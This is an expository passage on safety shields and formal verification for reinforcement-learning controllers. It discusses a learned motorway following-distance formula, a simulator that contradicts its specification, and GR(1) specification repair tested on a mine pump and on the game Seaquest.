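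Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 25 m/s, and the lead car can brake at 8 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the following car needs a gap of 39 m if its guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², and 13 m if it is 6 m/s². The 18.83 m gap that Baert and colleagues learned from motorway recordings is far too short in the first case and long enough in the second. A formula that includes only the gap cannot distinguish the two cases.

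Prebet and colleagues also found that the supplied simulator didn't match its written specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, "brake" lowers the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. A shield built on the specification would approve this action as braking.

The researchers retrained the network with commands that act directly on acceleration. They then searched for states covered by the proof in which the network's action would fail the runtime test. A network with no such states needs no shield, but both networks they checked had many. The shield normally intervenes only while the observed motion fits the model. Because the simulator differed from the model, this condition would have switched the shield off in most states, so they relaxed it.

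### What it would take to prove a learned formula

A rule learned entirely from demonstrations can have the wrong form, forbid every action in some states, or let the car enter states from which it can no longer comply. A parametric proof excludes the last two errors for the system as modelled. It can't show that the safety condition is the right one, and it needs much more human input: equations of motion, a controller, an invariant, a description of the sensor noise and a strategy for updating the bounds. However, of the 32 statements that Feng and colleagues had to prove for their case studies, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

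To prove the learned motorway formula $F$ in the same way, a designer would define "safe" as "$F$ is false" and go through it clause by clause. The minimum gap needs an invariant that includes speed. Behind a vehicle travelling at a steady, lower speed $v_p$, it would be

$$\text{gap}\ge18.83+\frac{(v-v_p)^2}{2b}.$$

For a car at 25 m/s approaching a queue at 5 m/s, with braking of 3 m/s², the required distance is 85.5 m. The learned formula permits gaps as short as 18.83 m, so the proof would have to add the missing 66.67 m.

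The proof would fail for other clauses. Attempting it would reveal, before the car drove, that the minimum speed and the minimum gap conflict in a traffic jam. Proving the minimum gap behind the car would require an assumption about the following driver, and proving the clauses about neighbouring lanes would require a model of the traffic there. If the motion has polynomial solutions and involves no unknown functions, an algorithm can in principle decide every such statement, but a designer would still have to fix the false ones.

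The designer could also replace 18.83 with a symbol, so that learning a new gap would not require a new proof, but the safety budget would not cover this symbol. A sensor reading measures a true deceleration with some noise, and the size of that noise can be tested. A recorded following distance is a driver's choice, and more than a third of the drivers in the recordings of German motorways followed too closely. Averaging more of these distances gives a better estimate of how closely people follow, but it does not bound how far that estimate is from a safe distance.

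### Repairing a specification during operation

Narrowing a range doesn't help when an assumption turns out to be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) changes the logical rules themselves. Its specifications require the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. They are written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic for which a program can compute a suitable controller efficiently.

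One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no defined behaviour.

When a checker detects a broken assumption, the agent pauses, and a program uses inductive logic programming to weaken the assumptions until they allow what just happened. If no controller can then meet all the guarantees, the program weakens those too and builds a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane.

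Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and tested them with it broken. The agent with the repairing shield met the repaired rules in every test. Another agent had a fixed shield that allowed any action when the guarantees conflicted. It never met the repaired rules, although it earned slightly more reward (−747 against −765). A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied but earned only −1,018. In the second experiment, the computer game Seaquest, a submarine began to use oxygen twice as fast as the specification assumed. The original shield failed to keep it from running out. The repairing shield succeeded by giving up the goal of reaching divers at some depths.

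The scores for the mine are measured against the repaired rules, and someone had to decide that methane matters more than flooding. The soundness theorem guarantees only that the new assumptions fit what happened and that some controller can meet the new guarantees, which may be weaker than the old ones. If every stricter repair fails, the procedure can end with a guarantee that is true whatever the system does.

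Timing is also a problem for a car. If the shield assumed braking of 6 m/s² and the checker detects during an emergency stop that the brakes deliver only 4, the car is already too close to the lorry. It can't pause while a program searches for a repair, and no repair exists that still forbids a collision. The method also needs a finite list of true-or-false facts, which suits a pump better than a car, whose speed and distance vary continuously. Georgescu and colleagues name the discrete model and the burden of repeated repairs as limitations.
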